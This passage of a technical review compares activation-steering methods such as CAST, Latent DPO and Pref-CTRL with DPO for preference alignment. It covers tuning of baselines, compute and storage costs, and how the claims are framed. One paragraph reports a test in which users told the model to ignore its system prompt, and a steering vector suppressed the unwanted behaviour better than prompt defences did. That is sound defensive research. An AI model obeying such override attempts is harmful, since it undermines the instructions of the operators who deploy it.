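The comparison on IMDb, where the task is to continue film reviews in a positive tone, is uneven in a different way because CAST's strength is adjustable. Zhang, Guo and colleagues plot CAST's sentiment score against its KL divergence from the SFT model at ten strengths, but they plot DPO as a single point because they tested one released model. Between two of the ten strengths, CAST's curve reaches DPO's sentiment score at a divergence of 0.0166, compared with 0.0183 for DPO. Retraining DPO at several values of β would give it a curve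 too, which could lie on either side of CAST's.

### What a single score leaves out

These methods may have practical advantages that a comparison of scores doesn't measure, however well the baselines are tuned. Training all of a model's weights with DPO produces a new model. CAST's controller for GPT-J is only 16,384 numbers, about 64 kilobytes, and can be switched off without changing the model's roughly 12 gigabytes of weights. A service could store thousands of these controllers and load the one each user needs.

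The clearest argument about computation comes from *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024). They point out that LoRA saves much less computation than memory, since every training step still runs through the whole language model. Their method, Latent DPO, trains an adapter once so that a vector of 32 numbers can guide the model's responses. For each new user, it then trains a small encoder, using a DPO loss on these vectors, to identify which ones lead to responses the user prefers. That second stage doesn't run the language model and takes 80 to 90% less time than DPO with LoRA or with trained soft prompts.

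Collecting the data can also take little effort. In the emotion study, vectors built from 100 examples per class worked well, and CAST used 240 training pairs on ConFiQA. Vectors also allow finer control than prompts. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues increased a vector's strength, the expressed emotion grew steadily, whereas asking for "slight" or "intense" anger in a prompt had much less effect. Adding a vector at every layer raised success on open answers to 92%, higher than with any prompt, but lowered fluency to 2.4 out of 5.

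A vector can also be harder for a user to override than a prompt. Wu and colleagues applied theirs in reverse to suppress a behaviour while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector trained with RePS scored 0.870, compared with 0.427 for the better of two prompt defences. Without such attacks, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector did.

DPO shares some of these advantages. A DPO adapter trained with LoRA can also be detached, and its strength can be scaled, as Wu and colleagues do with adapters trained with other losses. None of these comparisons includes a DPO adapter scaled this way. Testing one at several strengths would require no extra training and would show whether adjustability is an advantage of hidden-state methods or of small add-on modules in general.

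Editing at inference can also take a lot of compute. Pref-CTRL takes 100 gradient steps through a value network with about 34 million weights. At roughly four operations per weight and step, that adds 13 billion operations per token, about as many as a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate the token. A DPO model needs no extra computation once the adapter is merged into the weights. By the same rough count, DPO training with LoRA takes about three times as many operations per training token as Pref-CTRL's edits add per generated token. The edits would therefore use more compute than the whole DPO run once the model had generated about three tokens for every training token, even without counting the value network's training.

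### Equal to DPO, or better?

The papers make different claims, and baseline tuning affects them differently. Ashrafi and colleagues claim to score higher than RE-Control and about the same as DPO. Zhang, Guo and colleagues claim to roughly match DPO while training very few parameters. They also cite PaLRS, a 2026 method that extracts its vectors from preference pairs without training. Its developers report that it matches or beats DPO and SimPO on mathematics and code. Wu and colleagues make no claim about DPO.

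Zhang, Bai and colleagues claim that Latent DPO trains faster than DPO with LoRA and matches or exceeds its quality. Latent DPO scored 83.3 on film reviews and 63.4 on dialogue, compared with 80.8 and 62.0 for DPO with LoRA. The team ran DPO with the settings of the first DPO paper, whose learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was for training all the weights. If the LoRA runs kept that rate, it was probably too low, and a tuned LoRA baseline could close the gap of one to three points. Latent DPO would still train faster, because it leaves the language model out of the training loop.

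A claim that a method matches DPO is easier to defend than a claim that it beats DPO, but both need a well-tuned baseline. A method that ties with a DPO baseline scoring five points below its best is five points worse than well-tuned DPO. Whether such a gap matters depends on how the method is used. Losing two points may be worthwhile if it saves 80% on each of a thousand users, but may not be for a laboratory that trains one model for everyone.

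CAST's gains on top of DPO may also depend on how well the baseline was tuned. Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a controller on GPT-J's SFT model, then attached it to the released DPO model and adjusted only the controller's strength. The win rate on summaries rose from 62.1% to 68.6%, a gain of 6.5 points (interval 3.5 to 9.5). They take this as evidence that the two methods complement each other, which may be right. But the controller had learned from 8,192 preference pairs through a DPO-style loss, so the released model may just have had more to gain from preference training. On LION, where DPO started at 84.7%, the same step added only 0.9 points, with an interval that includes zero.
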